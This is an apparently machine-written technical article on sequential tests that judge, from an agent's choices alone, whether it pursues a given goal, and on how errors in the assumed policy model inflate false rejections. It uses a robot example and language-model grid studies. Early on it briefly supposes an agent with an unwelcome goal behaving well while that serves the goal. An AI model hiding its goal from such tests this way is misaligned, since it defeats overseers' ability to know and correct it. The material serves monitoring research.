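# Error guarantees of sequential goal tests when the model of the agent's behavior is wrong

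## How a sequential test rejects a candidate goal

A sequential goal test is a statistical procedure for deciding, from an agent's choices alone, whether the agent could be pursuing a particular goal. The agent can be a delivery robot, a trading program or a large language model that acts through software tools. The tester observes the choices one at a time, updates a measure of the evidence against the goal after each one, and rejects the goal once that measure passes a threshold fixed in advance. The method descends from the sequential tests that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. As with those tests, if the tester's assumptions hold, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis stays below a chosen number, such as 1%.

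Goals are worth testing because knowing an agent's goal helps predict what it will do in situations nobody has yet observed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established way to find out what an agent's goal is. They had a language model navigate small grid mazes toward a goal square, and in some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves led toward the key. An observer who saw only a few of those moves could not tell whether the agent was trying to reach the goal square or collect keys.

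An agent's behavior is limited evidence of its goal. An agent may fail at a goal because it lacks the skill, and an agent with an unwelcome goal may behave well for as long as that serves the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examine the model's internal activations. But testers often have no access to these and must rely on the agent's choices alone.

Researchers already run sequential tests on agents for related purposes. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a test that raises an alarm when a player's actions in a repeated or multi-stage game stop matching a specified policy. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language-model agent's run is heading for a wrong answer, so that the run can be stopped early. A goal test uses the same methods, but someone must first turn the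 goal into a prediction about actions.

### From a goal to action probabilities

A goal hypothesis is the claim that the agent pursues a particular goal, say goal A. This claim alone does not determine how likely the agent is to take each action, since agents err, explore and break ties. The test therefore also needs a policy model, an assumed rule that turns a goal into a probability for each available action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers an agent's reward function from its behavior, the usual term is "behavioural model". According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms in that field assume that the agent chooses optimally, follows the Boltzmann rule, or follows a related rule called maximum causal entropy.

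The Boltzmann rule, also called softmax, gives action a in situation s the probability

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the value of action a under the goal, which is roughly how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve if it starts with a. The sum runs over all available actions b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that it takes the best action approaches 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this range among the formula's practical advantages.

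Two arguments also support this particular formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from an agent that settles for somewhat less than the best reward. Among all choice rules with a given average shortfall, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond the shortfall itself. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the rule from axioms. Suppose the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, and not on which other actions are available. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, while the corresponding differences in value add. A function that turns sums into products in this way, and that favors better actions, has to be an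 exponential. Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an agent should choose, and a given agent may not choose that way.

In an invented example, a robot's goal is either to deliver parcels (goal A) or to keep its battery charged (goal B). At each query, the tester records whether the robot continues along its route (x), waits (y) or detours to the charger (z). Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of waiting to 0 under both goals. Under goal A, continuing is worth 0.83 and a detour is worth −3.40, because a detour delays every parcel on board. The battery is half full, so the actions differ little in value under goal B, where continuing is worth 0.29 and a detour is worth 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the two middle columns below.

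| Action | Model A (deliver) | Model B (charge) | Likelihood ratio B/A | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, goes on | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.55 |
| y, waits | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| z, detours | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 3.40 |

The likelihood ratio of an action is its probability under the rival goal's model divided by its probability under the tested goal's model. Here the tester tests goal A against the rival goal B. Waiting is uninformative, continuing is mild evidence for goal A, and one detour is strong evidence against it.

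### Wald's test

To combine several queries, the tester starts at 1 and multiplies by the ratio for each new action. Suppose the robot goes on twice, detours, waits, goes on, and detours again. The product moves from 1 to 0.58, 0.34, 10.1, 10.1, 5.8 and finally 175, so the six actions together are 175 times as probable under model B as under model A.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares this running ratio with two thresholds, a lower one below 1 and an upper one above 1. The tester keeps recording choices until the ratio reaches one of them. The tester then rejects goal A in favor of goal B if the ratio reached the upper threshold, or accepts goal A if it reached the lower one.

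The tester sets the thresholds from two error rates. The nominal error rate, α, is the highest allowed chance of rejecting goal A when model A is right, and γ is the highest allowed chance of accepting goal A when model B is right. The test rejects goal A when the sequence of actions is at least b times as probable under model B as under model A, where b is the upper threshold. Summed over all such sequences, the probability of rejection under model B is therefore at least b times the probability under model A. Since no probability exceeds 1, the probability under model A is at most 1/b. An upper threshold of 1/α is therefore enough to keep it within α, and the same argument with the models swapped gives γ for the lower threshold. *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) uses this argument to reach the approximate thresholds common in practice, (1 − γ)/α and γ/(1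 − α), which ignore how far the ratio overshoots a threshold when it crosses. With both error rates at 1%, the two methods give nearly the same thresholds, 100 and 0.01 for the safe version and 99 and 0.0101 for the approximate one. The test would accept goal A if the robot went on nine times in a row, since 0.58 to the ninth power is about 0.007, which is below either lower threshold.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of steps. The drift is the average step per action under the agent's true behavior. It is −0.34 if the robot follows model A and 0.80 if it follows model B. Lauritzen shows that the drift is always negative under model A and positive under model B when the two models differ. The logarithm is concave, so the average log ratio under model A is below the log of the average ratio, which is zero. The running ratio therefore trends down under model A and up under model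 B, so the test eventually ends.

No sequential test with error rates at least as low as the SPRT's has a smaller expected number of observations under either hypothesis. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this theorem "unexpectedly strong". In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) give the example of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. The best test of fixed size needs 280 flips. In their simulations, the SPRT stopped after an average of about 138 flips when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased.

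### E-values and the rule "reject at 1/α"

Wald's test assumes that the tester sets the stopping rule beforehand and keeps to it. People who monitor agents often cannot. The budget runs out, someone shuts the agent down, or the agent makes an odd choice at query 12 and the testers want to see ten more. A tester who computes an ordinary p-value after every observation and stops at the first one below 5% will, in typical problems, eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability 1. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that audits of AI systems often rest on 10 to 50 cases, with auditors deciding as they go which cases to add and when to stop.

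E-values are well suited to sequential testing. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang explain it as a bet in which a skeptic pays one dollar and receives the e-value in dollars. If the hypothesis is true, the skeptic cannot expect a profit, so a large payout is a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

The likelihood ratio of a single action qualifies. Under model A the robot's ratio has the expected value

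0.69 × (0.40/0.69) + 0.30 × (0.30/0.30) + 0.01 × (0.30/0.01) = 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.

The probabilities of model A cancel and leave those of model B, which add up to 1. The calculation holds even if model B is false or implausible. A badly chosen model B makes the test slow or unable to detect that model A is wrong, but it cannot raise the chance of rejecting model A when model A holds. The cancellation does require model A to give every action the robot might take a probability above zero, which the Boltzmann rule guarantees.

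The same holds query by query. Whatever has happened so far, the next ratio has mean 1 under model A, so the expected value of the running product after the next query equals its present value. Probabilists call such a process a martingale. The situation may change between queries, as long as the tester uses the action probabilities that each model gives for the situation at hand; Gauthier and colleagues prove this for games in which the players' own moves alter the state. A running product of this kind is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time, that is, whenever the tester stops by a rule that looks only at the past. (Not every e-process is a martingale. The wider definition becomes useful when a hypothesis covers many distributions at once.)

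Ville's inequality limits how likely the running product M is to reach a high level by bad luck. If model A is right, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) proves the inequality in the usual way, through optional stopping and Markov's inequality. In the robot's case, the proof fits in a paragraph.

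For any number of queries n, a tester can stop at the first query where M reaches 1/α, or at query n if that comes sooner. Until the tester stops, each query leaves the expected value of M unchanged, and M stays fixed afterward, so M still has expected value 1 at the stop. If p is the probability that M reaches 1/α by query n, then M at the stop is at least 1/α with probability p and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least p/α. Hence p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α. This holds for every n, so the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is also at most α.

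The test therefore rejects goal A when the running product reaches 1/α. For α = 0.01 the threshold is 100, the same as the SPRT's upper threshold, but this test has no lower threshold. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, trace this one-sided form to Herbert Robbins's "power-one tests", which stop only to reject. If model A is right, such a test most likely runs forever unless the tester stops it, and stopping early for any reason does not affect its validity.

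Ville's inequality gives an upper bound, and the actual probability can be well below it. For the robot, counting the sequences whose product reaches 100 under model A gives a probability of about 0.0034, roughly a third of the 0.01 bound. The gap arises because a detour multiplies the product by 30, so the product usually overshoots 100 by a wide margin.

### How fast the evidence grows

A guarantee against false alarms would be easy to give with a test that never rejects, so speed matters too. The relevant quantity is the growth rate, the average gain in log evidence per action when the tested hypothesis is false. If the robot really follows model B, it is

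0.40 × (−0.55) + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 3.40 = 0.80.

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of model B from model A, the average log likelihood ratio of B to A when the data come from B. Ramdas and Wang prove that no e-process for model A can grow faster than this rate in the long run when the data come from model B. KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence of model A from model B is 0.34, which is the rate at which the evidence falls when goal A's model is right.

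*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) approximates the waiting time as the log of the threshold, log(1/α), divided by the growth rate. For α = 0.01 and a growth rate of 0.80, this gives 4.61/0.80, or about six queries. This estimate also ignores overshoot, and an exact count for the robot gives a mean of 7.4 queries. Gauthier and colleagues allow for overshoot by adding the largest possible single step to the log threshold, which gives an upper bound of (4.61 + 3.40)/0.80, or about ten queries. By the first approximation, tightening α from 1% to 0.1% adds only about three queries, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the threshold.

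Nearly all of that speed comes from one rare action, the detour, which adds 1.02 nats to the sum, while going on subtracts 0.22. The total variation (TV) distance is much less sensitive to rare actions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For the robot, the event "detours" has probability 0.30 under model B and 0.01 under model A, and no other event has a larger difference, so the TV distance is 0.29. Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.29 + 0 + 0.29)/2, gives the same value.

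If the probability of a detour in model A is lowered from 0.01 to 0.001, and the probability of going on is raised by the same amount, the TV distance to model B barely changes, from 0.29 to 0.30, but the KL divergence rises from 0.80 to 1.49. The ratio for a single detour rises from 30 to 300, so a detour on the first query is enough to reject goal A at the 1% level. It would take a very long record to tell from observation whether a parcel-delivering robot detours once in a hundred queries or once in a thousand, yet the test's verdict can depend on that difference.

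### What the test rejects, and a wrong rejection

In statistical theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which is how Ramdas and Wang define it. "The robot's goal is to deliver parcels" becomes a hypothesis in this sense only when a policy model assigns the probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01 to the robot's actions. The test therefore rejects the combination of goal A, the Boltzmann rule, the values of the actions and β = 1, while readers want to know about the goal alone.

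Whether the test rejects that combination depends a good deal on the policy model. If β is doubled to 2 while both goals and all the values stay the same, model A gives a detour a probability of about 0.0002, and the likelihood ratio for a detour rises from 30 to about 1,500. The test would then reject "goal A" after one detour at the first query.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including the agent's competence and biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior regardless. So no record of choices counts against any goal without an assumption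 about the planner, which the policy model supplies in a goal test.

A robot may have goal A, delivering its parcels, but detour 30% of the time because a faulty gauge reads its battery as nearly empty. The test then rejects goal A within a few queries. This is not an error in the formal sense, because the robot's actions do not follow model A, but it is the wrong answer for someone who asked what the robot's goal is.

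A rejection is wrong if the agent does pursue the rejected goal, no matter why its actions differ from the policy model. Ville's inequality guarantees only that the chance of rejecting goal A is at most α when the robot's actions follow model A. If the policy model is exactly right, a robot that pursues goal A follows model A, so the chance of a wrong rejection is also at most α. Real agents depart from their policy models, and for them the inequality alone does not guarantee that limit.

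## Why no policy model fits an agent's behavior exactly

An agent's choices depend on its habits, beliefs, skills, available options and earlier actions as well as its goal. A policy model simple enough to write down leaves most of this out, so its probabilities can at best come close to the true ones. How much this weakens the test's error guarantees depends on the form of the model's error as well as its size.

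### How behavior departs from the model

An agent may choose by a different rule from the one the tester assumes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes many human biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. A lower discount factor makes the agent myopic, and a reward that weighs losses more heavily than gains makes it loss-averse. An agent can also act from habit, without using these values. Suppose our delivery robot follows model A, except that at 4% of queries it runs an old routine that ends at the charger. Overall, it goes on at 66% of queries, waits at 29% and detours at 5%, whereas model A predicts detours at 1%.

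False beliefs change behavior even when the rule of choice is right. The robot with the faulty battery gauge would be choosing sensibly if its battery were nearly empty. Chan and colleagues also simulated agents with an "illusion of control", which treat uncertain outcomes as more certain than they are. A lack of skill can look the same from outside, since a robot that misses a turn and ends up at the charger leaves the same record as one that went there on purpose.

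The tester may also be wrong about which options the agent has. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheap ones. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. If the road ahead is closed, the robot cannot go on, and the Boltzmann rule gives waiting a probability of 0.97 under goal A and 0.50 under goal B, so waiting is evidence for goal A. A tester who does not know about the closure still counts waiting as neutral.

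Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in simulated grid worlds, where an observer inferred a reward function from a simulated person's choice of route. When the observer's assumed set contained all of the person's routes plus a better one, the average loss from the error was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the assumed set also lacked some of the routes the person could take. In that case, the person's choice can be the worst route in the assumed set, and the observer then infers the opposite of the true reward. Other mismatches did no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues advise assuming too many options rather than too few.

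Finally, choices may depend on earlier choices. Suppose the robot chooses by model A at one query, repeats that action at the next nine, and then chooses afresh. Over a long record it goes on 69% of the time, waits 30% and detours 1%, as model A predicts. But one detour usually brings nine more, and two in a row multiply the likelihood ratio by 900. Model A is wrong about the probability of each action given the earlier ones, and a check of overall frequencies would not reveal the error. Learning causes a similar problem, because an agent's action probabilities change as it improves.

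Language model agents are likely to have this kind of dependence, since their earlier text often stays in their context. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, took part of a model's reasoning from one decision and pasted it after the prompt of another decision that had ended in a different move. When they forced the model to choose, it gave the move that matched the pasted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made 0.13 to 0.17. An agent that rereads its old reasoning may therefore repeat an old choice for reasons that have little to do with its goal.

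### What fitting β can repair

The usual remedy is to fit β to the agent's behavior. If the tester keeps goal A and its values, a long record of the robot with the old charging routine would lower the best-fitting β from 1 to 0.66.

| | Goes on | Waits | Detours | KL divergence of true behavior from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True behavior | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 | |
| Model A, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.041 |
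| Model A, β = 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.010 |

Fitting β removes about three quarters of the KL divergence. But lowering β makes every inferior action more likely, so the model now predicts too much waiting, and its TV distance from the true behavior rises from 0.04 to 0.06. No other β gives a lower KL divergence. The three action probabilities must add up to 1, so two of them can vary freely, and the single parameter β cannot set both independently.

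The same β must also fit every situation. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model chose an optimal move every time in grids without inner walls, but only 67% of the time in the most maze-like ones. Suppose the value of a move is minus the number of steps still needed after it. In a maze corridor, turning back then leaves two more steps than moving forward, and bumping into a side wall leaves one more, so a β of about 1.5 gives the observed 67%. With that β, the Boltzmann rule predicts at most 95% optimal moves in an open grid, where the language model made no errors. A β high enough for the open grid would predict about 96% in the corridor.

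Allowing any β also weakens the test. With β = 0.05, model A gives the three actions probabilities of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, close to model B's 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If the tester must rule out goal A at every β, a robot that follows model B produces at most 0.005 nats of evidence per query instead of 0.80. Rejecting goal A at the 1% level then takes roughly 800 queries or more, instead of about six.

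### When a small error leads to the wrong goal

The most developed theory of how these errors affect an inferred goal comes from inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how far an agent's behavior can depart from the assumed model before the observer infers the wrong reward function. The paper assumes unlimited data, so the observer knows the agent's action probabilities in every situation. It also assumes that these probabilities do not depend on the past, which excludes the copying robot.

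In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give a more general definition of robustness. Let f be the assumed rule that turns a reward function into action probabilities, and g the rule that the agent really follows. The assumed rule f is ε-robust to misspecification with g under four conditions:

1. If f applied to reward R₁ gives the same behavior as g applied to reward R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
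2. If f gives the same behavior for two rewards, those rewards are at most ε apart.
3. f can produce every behavior that g can produce.
4. f and g differ.

The first condition is the important one because an observer who uses f will settle on some R₁ that explains the behavior, and the condition keeps R₁ close to the true reward R₂. The ε in this condition is a distance between rewards, while the radius of a robust test, also written ε, is a distance between behaviors. Skalse and Abate mostly use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated.

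The 2023 paper considers only whether the inferred and true rewards are equivalent, without measuring the distance between them. It uses two senses of equivalence. In the weaker sense, the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The Boltzmann model achieves this exactly when the agent gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest probability. The robot with the charging routine meets this condition, at least in the situation in the example, since going on is still its most frequent action. In the stronger sense, the two rewards rank all policies alike. For this, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and β must be the same in every situation. Skalse and Abate also show that a model of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no misspecification.

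A wrong β is harmless in this theory because the observer can rescale the reward. Doubling β has the same effect on behavior as doubling every value, and neither changes which policies are better. A goal test fixes the values in advance, so rescaling cannot compensate for a wrong β. This is why doubling β had such a large effect on the robot's test.

The 2024 results on small errors are mostly negative. No model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, is ε-robust to all small changes in the action probabilities, for any ε below 1. Skalse and Abate explain this with a reward function multiplied by a tiny number. The agent then chooses almost at random, and would still do so if every reward had the opposite sign, so only a slight change in behavior separates a reward function from its opposite. Excluding small reward functions does not solve the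 problem, because large bonuses and penalties can cancel along every route and leave only tiny differences between policies.

An error in the discount factor, however small, also removes the guarantee for any ε below 0.5. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the agent's is 0.98. Adding 990 to the reward for the first leg of a route and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the route's value unchanged at 0.99, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so the observer cannot tell the altered reward from the original. At 0.98 the route gains 10, which may be enough to make it the agent's best choice. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about where actions lead. On a slippery grid, where a move to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability, a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal averages 1. If the observer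 wrongly believes that moves always go straight, moving right appears to earn −1.

These are worst-case results over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a restricted set of rewards might avoid some of them, provided the true reward is in the set. A goal test restricts the set severely. The robot's tester considers only two goals, and neither includes a bonus of 990 on one leg of a route. The models for these goals are 0.29 apart in TV distance, so if the robot's behavior is within 0.14 of the model for its true goal, it is closer to that model than to the other. A tester with unlimited data could then pick the nearer model and be right. A sequential test could still pick the wrong one, because a single rare action can decide the result.

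### A linear bound and its assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they show how to construct, for any set of observed actions, an agent whose behavior has an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the assumed model in every situation. Yet the observer's squared error about the reward parameter is more than half of the largest possible. The agent strongly favors tiny intervals around the observed actions. These intervals contain all the data but are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence.

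Hong and colleagues consider such an agent unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the bias around the data. They then prove a bound for better-behaved cases:

average of (inferred parameter − true parameter)² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the KL divergence of the agent's true behavior from the assumed model at the true reward, averaged over the situations the agent visits. The bound requires that only one reward parameter fits the data best. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log probability of each action curves downward at a rate of at least c as the reward parameter varies.

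With unlimited data, the observer picks the parameter with the highest average log-likelihood. No parameter can give a higher value than the agent's true action probabilities do, and the assumed model at the true parameter gives a value exactly D lower. The log-likelihood at the true parameter is therefore at most D below the observer's maximum. Because of the curvature, the log-likelihood at distance d from the maximum is at least (c/2)d² below it. The observer's error d therefore satisfies (c/2)d² ≤ D, which is the bound. Halving the guaranteed error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

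Experiments tested the bound in three small grid worlds, where a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stop worth 1. The person either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction or discounted the future too heavily. In further experiments with the video game Lunar Lander, the observer inferred the location of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power, and others had not finished training. Ten human players also took part, and a policy was trained to imitate them. They tended to crash because they did not allow enough for gravity. In the simulated cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. With the human data, it shrank steadily as the assumed model came closer to the players' behavior.

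This evidence suggests that ordinary biases do less harm than adversarial ones. But each experiment involved inferring only one number, and log-concavity can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is the best action at low and high values of the reward parameter but not in between. The constants can also be very large. For a wrong discount factor, they prove a separate bound on D. In their grid worlds, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that bound allows a D of up to 500 nats for a person who discounts at 0.97. This limit rules out almost nothing, because the robot's two models are only 0.80 nats apart.

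Skalse and Abate also object to the assumptions, because in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well, and two numerically similar reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders. The disagreement over discount factors arises largely because the cancelling bonuses in Skalse and Abate's example let many reward functions fit equally well, which Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption. A test of two named goals is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, but their bound applies to the best-fitting reward after all the data are in, and a sequential test can stop after a handful of actions.

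### Learning the choice rule from behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any goal fits any behavior if the choice rule is suitable, so a tester cannot learn both the agent's goal and its choice rule from the same record without an assumption from outside it. They also show that a preference for simple explanations is not enough. The robot's record fits a perfect maximizer that is rewarded for exactly the moves the robot makes, and it fits a perfect minimizer with the opposite reward equally well. Both explanations are about as short as a description of the behavior itself, while an explanation with a realistic goal and realistic biases is probably longer.

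The outside assumption about an agent's bias can be modest. Chan and colleagues simulated biased agents in 20 small random decision problems and had an observer infer the reward from their behavior. When the observer assumed the Boltzmann rule, the inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better. Mistaking one kind of myopia for another also did less harm than assuming the Boltzmann rule. These observers still had to know roughly what kind of bias to expect, and a tester facing an unfamiliar agent may not know that.

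Learning the bias from data has proved harder. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the choice rule and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers testing artificial agents have an advantage over those studying human behavior, because they can often assign the agent a goal and watch how it acts. They must then assume that the agent acts the same way when it has that goal without being assigned it.

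### Measurements on language model agents

The studies by Chan, Hong and their colleagues used simulated or human decision-makers. Two studies from 2026 examined an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, in grid worlds where the researchers could compute the best move at every step.

Arghal and colleagues found that an agent's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7 × 7 grids to 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the errors did not come from a preference for certain directions. But when two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. A policy model based only on reaching the goal square would give the two routes equal probability.

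Some of the errors seem to come from false beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the model's map of the walls, the goal and its own position from its internal activations. On average, 58% of the suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. This figure probably overstates the role of false beliefs. The decoder labeled only about 70–75% of squares correctly, and in open areas two of the four moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves would look optimal on a faulty map by chance.

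Agents also make errors when they have the facts right. Okcu and colleagues studied 3,194 decisions in a grid with a key and a locked door. They define the belief-action gap as the value the agent loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given its decoded beliefs. They estimated these values with a Boltzmann model fitted to the agent's own moves. The average gap was 0.47 when the agent had to move without reasoning first and 0.27 after it had reasoned, although its position on the grid was harder to decode after reasoning. They also questioned the agent about its surroundings while it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preferred move changed from optimal to suboptimal, all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct.

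On held-out data, the fitted Boltzmann model predicted 45% of the moves the agent made after reasoning and 29% of those it made without reasoning. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25%. Some of the error may not come from the Boltzmann rule, because the fitted values depended only on the square the agent would reach next, and an agent that sometimes moves at random is hard to predict even with a perfect model. But this model was fitted to the agent's own behavior, and a tester who derives the values from a hypothetical goal has less information.

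A tester also can't easily read the true probabilities from the model. Arghal and colleagues note that once the model has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The move varies between runs because the reasoning does, so they estimated action probabilities by running the agent 10 times on each grid. Ten runs cannot distinguish an action with a probability of 1% from one with a probability of 0.1%, and that difference can decide the result of the robot's test.

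Both studies used a small model, and the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably make far fewer mistakes in these grids. They would not necessarily be easier to test, because a tester who expects a more reliable agent will choose a higher β. A higher β makes each remaining mistake less probable under the true goal, and so stronger evidence against it.

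## What the error rate becomes when the model is wrong

Let Q be the true action distribution of an agent that does pursue goal A. If Q equals model A, the chance of wrongly rejecting goal A is at most α, by Ville's inequality. If Q differs from model A, that chance depends mainly on the means under Q of the likelihood ratio per action and of its logarithm. The mean of the logarithm is called the drift. Even when the drift is negative, so that the evidence against goal A shrinks in the long run, the chance of a wrong rejection can be many times α.

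The delivery robot with the old charging routine shows how this happens. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the routine causes extra detours only when the robot would otherwise have gone on. The robot then still waits at 30% of queries, as model A predicts, so if it detours at 5%, it goes on at 65%. Suppose also, for now, that each choice is independent of the earlier ones.

### When the guarantee survives

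The proof of Ville's inequality works even if model A is wrong, as long as the next query does not raise the expected value of the running product M. If the mean ratio under Q is at most 1, the expected value of M at any stopping time is also at most 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The chance of a wrong rejection then stays within α.

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) proves this for any two predictive models. The true distribution may change from one observation to the next, as long as the mean ratio is at most 1 given everything that has happened so far.

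For the robot, with q standing for the true probability of each action, the condition is

0.58·q(goes on) + 1·q(waits) + 30·q(detours) ≤ 1.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, this means the robot must go on at least 69 times as often as it takes a detour, no matter how often it waits. Model A has exactly this ratio, 0.69 to 0.01.

Consider a cautious robot that waits at 50% of queries, goes on at 49.4% and detours at 0.6%. Its TV distance from model A is 0.20, but its mean ratio is 0.97, so the guarantee holds. The robot that detours at 5% is only 0.04 from model A, yet its mean ratio is

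0.65 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.18.

The direction of the error therefore matters more here than its size. Choi shows that whenever the tested model and its rival differ, some true distributions are arbitrarily close to the tested model, in TV distance or KL divergence, and still have a mean ratio above 1.

### Wald's root

The robot that detours 5% of the time has a mean ratio above 1 but a drift of −0.18, so the running product almost surely tends to 0 as the record grows. But the test rejects goal A if the product ever reaches 1/α, and two early detours can be enough for that.

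A power of the ratio gives a limit on this risk. For any number s ≥ 0, let φ(s) be the average of the ratio raised to the power s, under Q. At s = 0 this average is 1, and its slope there equals the drift. If the drift is negative, φ first falls below 1. At s = 1 it equals the mean ratio, which is above 1, so it must come back up in between. Since φ is convex, it returns to 1 at exactly one positive value, h, which lies between 0 and 1. This h is Wald's root:

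E_Q[ratio^h] = 1.

Each query multiplies M^h by a factor with mean 1, so M^h is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. M reaches 1/α exactly when M^h reaches (1/α)^h, and by Ville's inequality for M^h, the probability of this is at most α^h.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Martingales, plain, sub, and super* (2011) gives the same limit for any random walk with negative drift and a positive root, with or without a lower threshold, so the limit applies to both Wald's two-sided test and the one-sided test. If the mean ratio is below 1, the same argument gives a root above 1 and a limit below α. For the cautious robot, the root h is about 1.06, which lowers the limit at a nominal 1% to about 0.75%.

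For the robot that detours at 5%, h solves

0.65 × 0.58^h + 0.30 + 0.05 × 30^h = 1,

which gives about 0.34. With α = 0.01, the limit is 0.01^0.34, or about 20%. The table shows how quickly this limit rises with the detour rate.

| Detour rate | Mean ratio | Drift | h | Limit on wrong rejection at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (model A) | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1 | 1% |
| 2% | 1.29 | −0.30 | 0.74 | 3.4% |
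| 3% | 1.59 | −0.26 | 0.57 | 7.2% |
| 5% | 2.18 | −0.18 | 0.34 | 20% |
| 8% | 3.06 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 61% |
| 12% | 4.24 | +0.09 | none | 100% |

The true error is somewhat lower than the limit because of overshoot. For the 5% robot, counting the sequences that reach the threshold gives an error of about 14%. In two thirds of those wrong rejections, the product reaches 100 within the first 13 queries at which the robot does not wait. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) treats a walk that moves up one level at a time. This walk cannot overshoot its threshold, so the formula gives the exact probability.

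Lowering α from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit for the 5% robot only from 20% to 9%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the tester would have to set α at about 0.0000015, which means a threshold of about 650,000 instead of 100. If the robot really followed model B, rejection would then take about 17 queries instead of six. The extra queries may be acceptable, but the tester can calculate this threshold only by knowing h, which depends on the unknown Q.

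### Simulations with a negative drift

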